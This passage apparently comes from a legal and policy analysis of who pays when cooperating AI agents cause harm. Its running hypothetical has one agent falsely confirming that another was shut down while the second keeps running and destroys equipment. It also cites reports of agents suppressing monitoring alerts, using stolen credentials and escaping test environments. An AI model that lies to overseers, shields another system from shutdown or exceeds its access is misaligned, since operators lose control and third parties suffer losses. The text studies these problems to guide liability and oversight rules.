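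*DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc.* (1992) shows how a loss is divided when one of the parties at fault cannot be sued. A mechanical grape harvester caught the arm of a 15-year-old farm worker while he was cleaning it. The jury found the manufacturer 40% at fault, the boy's employer 45% and the boy 15%. Workers' compensation law protected the employer from a lawsuit. The manufacturer owed 85% of the boy's $355,000 in economic damages, its own share plus the employer's, before any credit for benefits he had already received. It owed only 40% of his $300,000 in non-economic damages, and the California Supreme Court confirmed that he could not collect the employer's share of these from anyone.

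V's equipment and business losses are economic, so in California V would recover the full $10 million as long as one of the other companies could pay it. But if B had injured a patient and the jury awarded the patient $1 million for pain, Q's 15% share, $150,000, would go unpaid.

### How the rule affects precautions

The choice of rule also affects whether companies take care before anything goes wrong. As in the negligence example, suppose a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 4% to 1%, but this time X decides whether to buy it. Under the Hand formula, X is negligent without the safeguard but not with it.

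If X expects to pay only its 25% share, carelessness costs it $100,000 a year (4% × $2.5 million), so it saves money by skipping the safeguard. If X expects to pay the whole loss, carelessness costs it $400,000 a year, so it buys the safeguard.

Joint liability does not always have that effect, because X can recover the other companies' shares if they have money. X would buy the safeguard only if it expected to bear more than half of the loss. If only Q were insolvent, X would expect to pay about $118,000 a year and would still skip the safeguard. If Y were insolvent too, X's share would rise to 25/45 of the loss, or about $222,000 a year, and buying the safeguard would be cheaper.

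*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) makes the general case for joint liability using two firms that dump waste in the same landfill. If one firm is careful and the other is negligent, the negligent firm pays for all the extra damage under joint liability, but only a share proportional to its waste under several liability. Nobody pays the rest, because the careful firm owes nothing. This argument is less persuasive where juries divide losses by fault. Juries would then assign no share to a careful company, so a company that was the only careless one would owe 100% under either rule.

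Joint liability can also weaken companies' incentive to limit damage when they have few assets. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect, in which one firm's insolvency leaves the other with a bill so large that it behaves as if it were insolvent too. A company that would go bankrupt anyway saves nothing by keeping the damage smaller. They conclude that neither rule is always better when the firms' assets are limited.

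### Settling with some of the companies

V will probably try to settle with some of the companies before trial, and joint liability can make this harder. Kornhauser and Revesz use an example with two equally responsible defendants. Adapted to V's loss, the example would involve only X and Y, and V would have a 50% chance of winning against each.

Under several liability, V expects to recover $5 million at trial. Under joint liability, V recovers its full loss by beating either company. If the two results are independent, V has a 75% chance of winning at least once and expects $7.5 million, so it would want $3.75 million from each company to settle. But if X pays that amount, V's claim against Y falls to $6.25 million. Y has a 50% chance of losing, so it expects to pay $3.125 million if it goes to trial, ignoring legal fees, and will refuse to settle for $3.75 million. X can refuse for the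 same reason if it expects Y to settle.

If both cases depend on the same disputed fact, V wins both or neither, with an expected recovery of $5 million. After X settled for $2.5 million, Y would face a 50% chance of owing $7.5 million, so it would prefer to settle for $2.5 million as well. These figures assume that a settlement reduces V's remaining claim by the amount paid and protects the settling company from contribution claims.

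V's real case falls between the two. Both claims depend on proof that B destroyed the equipment, but the disputes over A's design and B's design are separate. If V has strong evidence that B destroyed the equipment, most of the remaining uncertainty will be about the two designs, which makes a settlement with both companies less likely.

### Tracing a failure to its source

To divide fault sensibly, a jury needs to know what each AI system did. Srinivasan argues that without a record of what passed between AI agents, a claimant can hardly prove which one caused the harm, and the court has no evidence for dividing the fault. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls the difficulty of tracking accountability across many AI agents a "problem of many hands".

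*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well software can trace a failure to the AI agent and step that caused it, using 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best automated methods found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. The work was also hard for the experts, who spent 84 hours on it between them and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial judgements.

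Better records make failures easier to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded that developers could not reliably trace the failure in at least 21% of the earlier cases because the logs recorded only the AI agents' outputs, not their inputs. They collected 220 new failures with complete records and compared the results with and without the inputs.

Newer methods also help. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns each log into a map of how one agent's output affected the next, then searches backwards for the origin of the error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to rank log entries by how likely each was to be the decisive error.

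| Test | Right AI agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 66% | 30% |
| Bakish and colleagues, automatically assembled systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, a system built by hand | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Duan and colleagues, errors planted by researchers | Not comparable | 90.9% |
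| Duan and colleagues, natural failures | Not measured | 27.1% |

The tests differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. The large gap in Duan and colleagues' results matters more, because it suggests that success with planted errors is weak evidence of success with real ones.

Finding the step where an agent went wrong is harder than naming the agent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one older model named the right agent in 59.8% of cases on the hand-built system but found the right step in only 6.9%, and remarks that a model used this way "often blames the right agent for the wrong reason". The step matters in V's case because X and P owe nothing for damage that came before A's false report. A method that names the right agent two times in three may therefore not be enough, even though V has to show only that its account is more likely true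 than not. A federal judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence would also consider the method's error rate.

Ordinary monitoring may not supply the records an expert needs. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted errors in simulated workflows and gave five models different versions of the logs. When the logs contained only the kind of fields that common monitoring standards cover, the models almost always recognised that something had gone wrong, but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. With full logs, they found the origin in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Removing the content of the agents' decisions from the logs reduced that rate to zero for every model. P could therefore have logs showing that B failed to stop, but be unable to show whether A or B was responsible.

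Zhu and Pu also built pairs of cases that had different origins but looked identical in the logs. The only correct response was to decline to name an origin, yet two of the five models named one every time, even when told to check whether the evidence was sufficient. An expert who used such a model could confidently give a jury an answer that the evidence did not support.

Even with perfect records, people can disagree about what counts as the cause of a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) found that experts differed over which step had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the task should have gone. The paper argues that earlier tests underrated models by accepting only one answer.

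The tests' definitions would give different results in the example. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive mistake, which could be B's. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed, which points to A. X and Y can both be legally at fault, so a jury needs a reliable account of what happened more than it needs a single culprit.

These tests probably make tracing look easier than it would be for V. They mostly used ordinary failures at research and programming tasks, with all the records in one place. V's evidence is spread across several companies and includes a false report from A.

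### When nobody can tell which company did it

Courts have sometimes helped victims who could not prove who had injured them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove which hunter had fired it. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his.

V does not need this rule in the basic example, because B did the damage and A made the false report. Suppose instead that P's servers also ran C, another customer's AI agent. Both B and C kept running after stop orders, and the logs that would have shown which of them destroyed the equipment are missing. If V could prove that both developers had been careless, each developer would have to show that its own agent did not destroy the equipment.

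Proving that both developers were careless is the difficult part. The *Summers* court also thought the hunters were better placed than their victim to explain what happened. Here P may be the only company that ever had the logs, so the two developers may know no more than V does. It would still be fairer for one of two careless developers to bear that uncertainty than for V to.

The plaintiff in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) had a tumour that she attributed to DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify the one that had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Under this rule, known as market-share liability, each maker would pay in proportion to its share of the market.

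V might try market-share liability if A had hired an unidentified AI agent from a marketplace and that agent had falsely confirmed the shutdown. A developer that supplied 30% of the agents on the marketplace would pay 30% of the loss. But the companies in *Sindell* had made the drug from an identical formula, whereas AI agents can differ greatly in how often they misreport a shutdown. Courts in most states have rejected the theory even for drugs, according to Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability*. Reed Smith defends manufacturers and welcomes this trend, but its survey is still a good reason for V not to rely on the theory.

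Concert of action makes everyone who joins in a shared wrongful plan liable for the result. If two drivers race on a public road and one hits a pedestrian, both are liable. Agents A and B may have cooperated similarly, but the law requires an understanding between people or companies. P and Q agreed on hosting, but they did not agree to leave B running after the stop order. If their managers had agreed to keep B running in defiance of a regulator, the doctrine would apply, and V could collect the whole loss from either company, even in Minnesota.

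### Presuming that one company is responsible

Srinivasan proposes that legislators decide in advance who pays when AI agents from different companies combine without human approval. She suggests three rules: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent "bears primary responsibility", which a court would accept unless the developer disproved it.

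Proportional fault would help V least, because the jury would still need evidence of what each system did. Joint liability would leave that problem to the companies, which would have to divide the loss among themselves after V had been paid. The presumption would go further by giving V a particular company to sue before anyone had traced the failure.

It is less clear which company that would be. If A had hired another company's AI agent from a marketplace, A would be the coordinating agent and X would face the presumption. In the basic example, A did not choose B or give it any work, and only had the power to stop it. A legislature could define coordination to include that power, but the presumption would then fall on X, which was 25% at fault, rather than Y, which was 40% at fault.

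X might also be unable to rebut the presumption, because P holds the logs and decided to put A in charge of shutdowns. The presumption would work better if it applied to the company that controlled the coordinating agent and could have kept its records. In the example, that is usually P, but it would be X if X ran A as a service. The law should also specify whether "primary responsibility" means a larger final share or only a duty to pay V first and recover the rest from the others. The second meaning would protect V without making X or P pay for Y's mistakes.

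Haykel proposes a narrower presumption against developers. It would apply only if the claimant showed that the harm resulted from an AI agent's departure from published reliability methods or industry best practices. The developer could rebut it by proving that it had complied or, where no standards existed, that it had maintained reasonable safeguards. Haykel argues on economic grounds that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which is often the developer, as with X's shutdown check. But Haykel acknowledges that the industry lacks clear standards, so V might struggle to trigger the presumption.

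Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would instead place more responsibility on the parties further down the chain. Burgess relies on promise theory, a way of modelling systems whose parts make their own decisions. Under its "Downstream Principle", whoever receives a service chooses whether to rely on it and is therefore responsible for that choice. P chose to accept A's report and Q chose to accept P's, so both would be more responsible than X.

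This is a useful reminder that P and Q could have checked. As a legal rule, it would be hard on V, because the company farthest downstream is Q, which has no money. It would also give X little reason to fix A. Burgess accepts that assigning fault in complicated systems will often require a compromise among several parties, which is close to what comparative fault already provides.

### Indemnities and insurance

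The four companies may have changed these results by contract. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. If Q had promised to indemnify P for any harm done by Q's software, P could claim its $2.35 million from Q, but the promise would be worthless because Q is insolvent.

A limit on liability can matter more. Suppose that X's contract with P caps what X owes P at $100,000, and V collects the whole $10 million from P. P would normally recover $2.94 million from X. If the court reads the cap as covering contribution claims, P recovers only $100,000 and bears the rest of X's share. V never signed the contract, so the cap does not reduce what V can collect from X directly. P would therefore want V to sue X as well.

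P should also be careful about paying V too early. The common law does not allow indemnity for voluntary payments, according to the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's chart *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (updated June 2026). If P compensated V out of goodwill before anyone had made a claim, it might be unable to recover the money.

An insurer can still pay when its customer is insolvent, so V would probably receive the missing $1.5 million if Q had a policy covering B's conduct. Standard American general liability policies cover accidental damage to tangible property, so they could cover the destruction of V's equipment, but they do not treat electronic data as tangible property. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. If Q's policy contained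 one, the policy would not cover the risk that Q created by running B. Q might have bought separate cover for technology or cyber risks, but V has no control over that.

A company can also limit its losses by selling an AI agent through a subsidiary with few assets. If X sold A this way, V could usually collect only from the subsidiary, since courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. A legislature could respond by requiring companies to insure AI agents that can affect outsiders, as most states do for cars.

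Some proposals would instead protect developers from liability. Haykel describes a 2025 California bill, SB 813, that would give developers a defence to some injury and property damage claims if they passed private safety audits. If X had such a defence, under several liability V would lose X's 25% share as well as Q's, and would recover only $6 million. Under joint liability, Y and P might have to cover X's share, as the manufacturer in *DaFonte* had to cover the employer's share of the economic damages. Haykel doubts that the science of AI reliability is mature enough to justify immunity.

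### Paying victims without finding fault

Haykel's last option is a no-fault scheme, which compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The United States has run such a scheme for vaccine injuries since 1988, funded by a tax on each dose. V would have to prove that an AI agent caused the loss, but would not have to show whether A or B failed or which company was careless.

A levy on the companies that use AI agents could pay for the fund. If 100 hosting firms each face a 4% yearly chance of causing a $10 million loss, the fund needs $40 million a year, or $400,000 from each firm. A flat levy would give P no reason to buy a safeguard, because P would pay the same either way. If the levy fell to $100,000 for firms whose safeguards cut the risk to 1%, P would save $300,000 on the levy by spending $200,000 on a safeguard. The fund would then need inspectors to confirm that the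 safeguards worked, and reliable figures for the risk, which nobody has yet.

The fund might also exclude V. The vaccine programme covers injury and death but does not compensate businesses for damaged equipment. A legislature designing a fund for AI would probably put injured people first and expect companies such as V to insure their own property. V's insurer would pay for the equipment and then sue X, Y and P in V's place, so the courts would still have to divide the loss.

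## Duties on companies to stop, log and report

A statute can require a company to take precautions, such as testing a model or keeping a log, whereas insurers and courts divide a loss after it has happened. A regulator could fine a company for breaking such a rule even if B had harmed nobody. The usual sanction is a civil penalty, so the regulator would not have to prove that anyone intended the failure.

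A broken rule can also help V in a negligence case. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died when a car hit the buggy he was driving at night without the lights that a statute required. New York's highest court held that leaving the lights off without an excuse was negligence in itself, known as negligence per se. California presumes that a defendant who breaks such a rule was careless, unless the defendant did what a reasonable person trying to comply would have done. Some other states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence.

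The harm must be of the kind that the legislature meant the statute to prevent. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. The owner of the sheep lost the case because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading.

V must also show that obeying the rule would have prevented the loss, which is difficult when the rule concerns reporting. With a 15-day deadline, X could discover A's false report immediately and still comply by notifying the state 12 days after B had stopped. V would have a stronger case if X had hidden an earlier failure and reporting it would have led P to stop relying on A.

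### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). P and Q trained no models, so they have no duties under the law. If X built A on a licensed model, the duties fall on the model's maker. We assume that X and Y each trained a frontier model.

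A frontier developer must report every "critical safety incident", a term that covers four categories. The first is death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the third is death or injury from loss of control. V has lost only equipment, so the second is the most likely to apply. But a catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. V's loss of $10 million is 1% of the property damage threshold.

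The fourth category applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine that developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The statute's deception category mentions only the developer. A deceived P and Q, but neither of them developed A. The attorney general could argue that X relies on its customers to supervise A, so deceiving them also undermines X's monitoring. This argument is weak because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading the control of its "frontier developer or user". A court would probably conclude that the legislature left users out of the deception category on purpose.

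The result changes if X developed both systems and its own staff ordered the shutdown, because A would then have lied to its developer to defeat the developer's controls. The statute does not say that those controls must apply to the model that lies, so X might have to report that one of its models had protected another. X would still have to decide whether the lie showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's disclosure that its internal AI agents could suppress monitoring alerts is closer to this category than anything in the basic example. According to Boone, California's attorney general also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

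The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

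Legislators loosened the bill to meet objections. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists their changes, which include cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, dropping independent audits and limiting some incident categories to events that cause actual harm. Without audits, the state may not learn of violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act protects employees who assess these risks if they report a violation, so an engineer in that role at X could tell the attorney general about a hidden incident.

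X is more likely to violate the Act's separate requirement that large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. If X promised in its framework to test each model for interference with other systems' shutdowns, but released A without running the test, X would have broken the law on the day of release, before A managed any servers. V could not sue under SB 53, but the Act preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so V could offer the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. X would reply, as in *Gorris*, that the legislature was trying to prevent catastrophes, not a $10 million loss.

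### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments brought it closer to California's law. The amending bill, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), uses the same four categories of incident, so A's lie to P and Q falls outside this law too.

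The original bill might have required X to report A's conduct even if B had caused no damage. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes a version that covered models acting without a user's request and the loss of human control, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include "events that haven't yet led to harm". The state would still have had to link one hosting failure to a risk of critical harm.

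New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and the period can start sooner. It begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough information to reasonably believe one has, so X could not gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. B ran for exactly 72 hours, so a report that met the deadline could still arrive too late for V.

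The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not let private parties sue. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress could override all three laws. A House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Senate negotiators have a draft that would also override them. If Congress passed either draft without adding a federal reporting duty, X might have nobody to report to in the United States.

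### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to Nemko's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*, providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

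A serious incident is a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several harms, including serious harm to property. The definition applies regardless of whom the system deceived, and it has no billion-dollar threshold. If X and Y sell their models in the EU and B destroyed $10 million of V's equipment there, both developers would probably have to report the incident. A purely financial loss is harder to describe as harm to property.

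Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious property damage. Signatories must also assess the systemic risk of loss of control, which the code describes as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording fits A's effect on B, even though another company made B. A signatory in X's position should therefore test whether its model interferes with the shutdown of other companies' systems.

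| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must X report $10 million of destroyed equipment? | No | No | Probably |
| Must X report a lie to P that causes no damage? | No | No | No |
| Must X report a lie to X that causes no damage? | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, on the same condition | Generally no, though X must assess the risk |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
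| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Act's rules for AI models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. A developer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €60 million, none of which would go to V.

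The first test of these powers concerns the summer's break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. The questions cover security, outside evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

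Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### The research exemption

Both break-ins happened during tests, and the companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover those tests. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

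Commentators already disagreed about whether the Act covers unreleased models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of Article 2(1) under which the Act would apply to models that a company uses only internally, and examines the objections to them. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider*, a guide from the law firm Weil, advises that purely internal use is generally exempt, unless the company needs the model to supply a product or service or the model affects people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is exempt. This matters in the OpenAI case because OpenAI says that a model it used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

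Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase fits the AI agents' escape poorly because the Act uses it for planned trials of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. According to Stanciuc, sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strongest for a model already on the EU market. If the company never released the model, the exemption may well apply.

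X and Y could not use the exemption, because A and B were already on the market.

### Stopping an AI agent and confirming that it has stopped

None of these laws requires P to check that B has stopped. Four other duties would help more directly. Some come from published proposals, and others would extend existing law to cases like this one.

| Duty | Origin | Who would bear it | Breach in the example |
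|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI agents stoppable | Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, for the most expensive models; extended here to all deployers and to confirming the stop | Developers and deployers | P has no way to stop B and confirm it except through A |
| Log each hand-off | An extension of the EU's logging rules for high-risk systems | Deployers | P keeps A's report but no record of the command A sent |
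| Verifiable identity | Chan, Kolt and colleagues; voluntary work by NIST and Singapore | Developers and deployers | None, unless A relies on an unidentified AI agent |
| Warn the other operator | An extension of data-breach law | Whichever company learns of the failure | P's staff see the alert and do not tell Q |

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the models they controlled. By 2027 it would have covered models above a computing threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down certain customers' models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and Wiener left the full shutdown requirement out of SB 53.

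Even if SB 1047 had covered every company in the example, it might not have helped V. P ran the servers and could have stopped B at any time, but it had no reliable way to find out that B was still running. A useful duty would require deployers to confirm each shutdown by a method that does not depend on the AI agent carrying it out. Under that duty, P would be in breach from the day it put A in sole charge, whether or not A made a false report.

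In the earlier example, staff could confirm P's 200 shutdowns for $20,000 a year, or $100 each, while an independent system would cost $200,000. At $100 each, human checks would be impractical for a company that starts and stops 10,000 short-lived AI agents a day, because they would cost $1 million a day. The law would have to allow automatic checks for routine shutdowns and reserve human checks for systems that could do serious damage.

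OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made a broader argument against SB 1047, saying it would "threaten growth, slow the pace of innovation" (Maginative, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). That is a weak objection to a check that costs $20,000. Newsom complained that the bill ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous. His objection is more relevant to A, because managing servers may not require a model that cost $100 million to train.

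The more serious objection is that stopping a system can itself cause harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. If B were scheduling a hospital's operations, P should not shut B down without arranging a replacement. A duty to be able to stop B should therefore allow discretion over when and how to do so. It should also require the stop mechanism to be secured, since a hacker who gained control of it could shut down the service for every customer at once.

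The EU AI Act already contains a similar duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Whoever oversees such a system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The EU has postponed these rules, and A would probably fall outside them unless P's servers counted as critical digital infrastructure.

A draft bill from U.S. Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a release would not stop an AI agent already in use. The duty of care might require companies to confirm that an agent has shut down, but only if a regulator or court interpreted it that way.

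### Logging each hand-off

The EU's rules for high-risk systems will require automatic logs, which deployers must generally keep for at least six months. If the rule were extended to the example, both sides would keep matching records whenever one AI agent, person or company passed an instruction or a result to another.

Q and P would each hold a copy of the stop order. P would also have its order to A, A's command to the server, the server's response and A's report. Software could automatically compare the response with the report. If A had reported success without sending any command, P could have found out within minutes, so the duty would help prevent the loss as well as prove who caused it.

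Records are cheap to store. If P's AI agents made a million hand-offs a day and each record took up 100 kilobytes, a year's records would come to 36,500 gigabytes. Storing them at two cents per gigabyte a month would cost about $8,800 a year. P could cut this to under $200 by recording only two kilobytes per hand-off, such as the time, the sender and the recipient. But Zhu and Pu's experiments suggest that the saving would not be worth it, because no model could trace a failure once they had removed the content of the agents' decisions.

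The main objection is confidentiality. Complete records would contain customers' business secrets and personal data, and a hacker could get them all by breaking into one place. Shorter retention periods and encryption would reduce the danger but not remove it. The law would also have to keep the records out of A's control, since P gains little from a log that A can edit.

### Verifiable identity

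An AI agent can carry a digital credential that names the company responsible for it. The agent signs each message with a secret key, and the recipient checks the signature with the credential's issuer, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024).

Governments have begun to work on identifying AI agents but have not made it compulsory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and identity is one of the subjects it covers. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI recommends giving each AI agent its own identity and linking it to a responsible person or organisation. P does not break the law by ignoring voluntary guidance, but V could cite it as evidence of what a careful company does.

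Identifying who runs each agent would add little to the basic example, in which everyone already knows who runs A and B. It would matter if A hired a stranger's AI agent to stop B. Under a mandatory scheme, R would be in breach if it offered an agent without a credential, and P would be in breach if it let A accept an unsigned confirmation. V could then find R and sue it.

The main expenses of signing messages are agreeing on a common standard, checking the companies that apply and cancelling stolen credentials. The signing itself costs almost nothing. These expenses would be hardest on small developers. A central register could expose which businesses use which AI agents.

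The main objection is that a signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. A's false report would have carried a valid signature. An identity scheme would also have to assume that some AI agents will try to use another agent's key, since OpenAI said, according to Boone, that its AI used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers.

### Warning the other operator

California and New York keep incident reports confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information starting in 2027, and New York's office will do the same starting in 2028. Even if X reported A's conduct on time, neither law would require X to tell Q, Y or V.

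Data-breach law is a better model. In California, a business that holds personal data for someone else must notify the data's owner immediately after discovering a breach. A similar rule could apply to any company that learns its AI agent has hidden another system or kept it running. The company would have to tell that system's operator at once and warn any outsider it knew to be in danger. A developer that found such behaviour in testing would have to warn its customers.

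P would be in breach in the ignored-alert variant, but not in the basic example, because there it believed A's report. Suppose the alert came 24 hours after the stop order and V's loss grew evenly over the three days. If P had called Q within four hours of it and they had stopped B immediately, V would have lost about $3.9 million instead of $10 million.

A call takes little effort, but P must know whom to call, which is easy when the other operator is a customer and hard when the other system came from a marketplace. If the duty covers every suspicion, companies might send so many warnings that nobody reads them. That risk is much smaller if the duty covers only confirmed failures, since at the error rate in the earlier example A would misreport two shutdowns a year at P.

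Companies will object more strongly that warnings invite lawsuits. If P tells Q that A made a false report, V's lawyers will want to show that message to a jury. Federal evidence law already addresses a similar problem by barring claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. A legislature could protect warnings in the same way. V could still use the logs to prove P's carelessness, and P would have less reason to keep quiet while B was still running.

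## Duties placed on the AI agent itself

Legislators could also impose a duty on A itself. A could not pay damages for breaching it, because software owns nothing. But the duty would allow a court to find that A had done wrong, and several of V's claims currently fail because no court can make that finding.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues make the fullest proposal of this kind in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They would make an AI agent a "legal actor", meaning that the law treats its actions as its own and imposes duties on it. The agent would not be a legal person and would need no rights. The law already gives babies rights without duties, but the only historical precedent O'Keefe and colleagues find for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model.

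They justify this on the grounds that an AI agent can read a law and adjust what it does. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

The law would also require people to build AI agents that comply. A law-following AI refuses unlawful orders and does not use unlawful means to carry out lawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which serves its principal loyally and breaks the law whenever that is advantageous. A is not a henchman, because it acted against the wishes of both P and Q. The ability to refuse unlawful orders would not have helped, since the order to stop B was lawful. The proposal matters for V because it would also give A duties that apply regardless of what anyone told it.

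They are most confident that the law should require compliance by design for AI agents that exercise government power, and unsure when it should do so elsewhere, so a private hosting company is not their strongest case. One of their sample rules would make anyone who deploys an AI agent strictly liable if the agent is not law-following. By "deploying" they mean making the agent available for others to use, so this rule would apply to X. Under another sample rule, P, as the user, would be liable only if it knew that A was not law-following.

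### What the duty would add to V's case

Vicarious liability requires a tort by the subordinate, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a statute forbade AI agents to help another AI system escape lawful control, and made this a duty owed to anyone the escape might harm. A's false report would then be a wrong against V. If the statute didn't specify to whom the duty was owed, P could reply that it protected only the companies A had deceived. V would still have to persuade the court to treat A like an employee, unless the statute settled that too.

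An aiding claim also requires that A helped a wrongdoer, so B would need its own duty to stop when ordered. That duty adds little in the basic example, because P's staff knew nothing and P could be only vicariously liable for A's help. It adds more in the ignored-alert variant. Staff who knew that B was defying a stop order would know of B's breach, and V would no longer have to show that Q was at fault. But if A never passed the order on, B did not defy it, and the claim fails again.

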